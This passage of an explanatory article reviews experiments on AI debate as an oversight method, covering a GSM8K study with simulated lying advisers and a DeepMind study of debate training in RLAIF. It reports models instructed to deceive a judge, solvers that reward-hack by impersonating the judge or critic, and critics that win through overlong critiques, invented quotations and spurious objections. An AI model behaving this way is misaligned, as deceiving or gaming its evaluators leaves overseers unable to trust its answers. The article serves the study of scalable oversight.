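Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the advisers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The Claude models sometimes had a calculator, which the judge lacked. The researchers used Brier scores instead of logarithmic ones, which can be infinite when a judge is certain. Their formula then simplifies to 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false)), so half of each score is the difference between the probabilities the judge assigns to the true and false answers.

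| Method | Agent score difference | Gap in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 |
| Unassisted judge | 1.24 | 62 |
| One argument, no conversation | 1.23 | 61 |
| Assigned consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 |

The judge did far worse with a consultant than alone. A study that compared debate only with consultancy would therefore have reported a very large advantage for debate, most of it due to the harm done by the consultant. Compared with the unassisted judge, debate raised the average belief in the true answer only from 81% to about 85%, and on 100 easy questions this difference could be chance.

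Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate, since a single argument without a conversation did little harm. But they also gave the AIs different instructions, telling the consultant that its sole goal was to convince the judge and telling the AI that wrote a single argument to expect an opponent. Giving both the same instructions would show how much of the difference comes from the conversation.

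An average can also hide questions on which the AI does better by lying. If the score is +0.5 on nine questions and −1 on the tenth, the average is positive, but an AI that chose each answer separately would still lie on the tenth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest looking at the worst scores too.

The main limitation is that the lies are simulated. The researchers tell a model to argue for the false answer and assume that it does so about as well as a model that deceives unprompted. Today's models may lie clumsily when told to, as GPT-4 seems to have done in Michael and colleagues' work, which would make *p*(false) too low and the method look safer than it is.

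### Letting the AI learn from the judge

Researchers can train an AI on the judge's verdicts instead of guessing how it would respond to that reward. They use an answer key, which the AI never sees, to check whether its answers improve. They can also watch for reward hacking, in which the AI learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

An approximation that takes little compute is to generate many answers and keep the one the judge rates highest. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, selecting from up to 20 answers to programming questions this way raised the share of answers the judge approved but lowered the share that were right. Adding a critic removed this effect. The test had only 10 questions, and the small further gains in accuracy weren't significant.

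Kenton, Janzer and colleagues carried out the full training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a model in place of the human rater. Their baseline is close to the experiment Roger had wanted. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash solves a hard mathematics problem and explains its solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether to accept the answer, and the solver's reward is the share of votes that accept it. In the debate version, the same model that solves the problem also plays a critic, whose reward is the share of votes that reject the answer.

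With the baseline, accuracy rose and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising, so the adviser went from learning to be right to learning to be convincing. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, for example by announcing a verdict. With debate, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and accuracy held near its peak.

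Debate training peaked at 74.7% accuracy and the baseline at 72.6%. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and answer-key training. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point difference in peaks. Comparing peaks favors the baseline, because knowing when to stop training requires an answer key, which a developer who needed an AI judge wouldn't have.

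But the critic was not the only difference between the two versions. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and they used only half of each batch to train the model to solve problems. Slower learning alone could delay reward hacking, and a baseline trained at the same slower rate would show by how much. Another of their results suggests that the exchange itself matters. With a weakened judge, critique plus rebuttal protected both the judge's performance and the accuracy of the answers better than critique alone. Rebuttal may therefore help in training, even though it added almost nothing in the experiments without training.

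Simpler alternatives did no better. When the judge chose between two independently written solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline, so comparing two answers was not enough to prevent exploitation. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

The critic can exploit the judge as well. Without a limit on length, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, and Kenton and colleagues think debate training produces this behavior by default. They prevented it by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also limits how well an honest critic can explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent study that also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that study, the solver's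 accuracy increased, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge got worse. Reporting only the solver's accuracy or only the judge's would have missed part of this result.

Kenton and colleagues also started some runs with instructions to give wrong answers. During training, these models reached about the same peak accuracy as the others, with or without a critic. This tests more than the agent score difference does, because the models could have kept lying and learned not to. But it is a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge, because the dishonesty came from a prompt rather than from earlier training.
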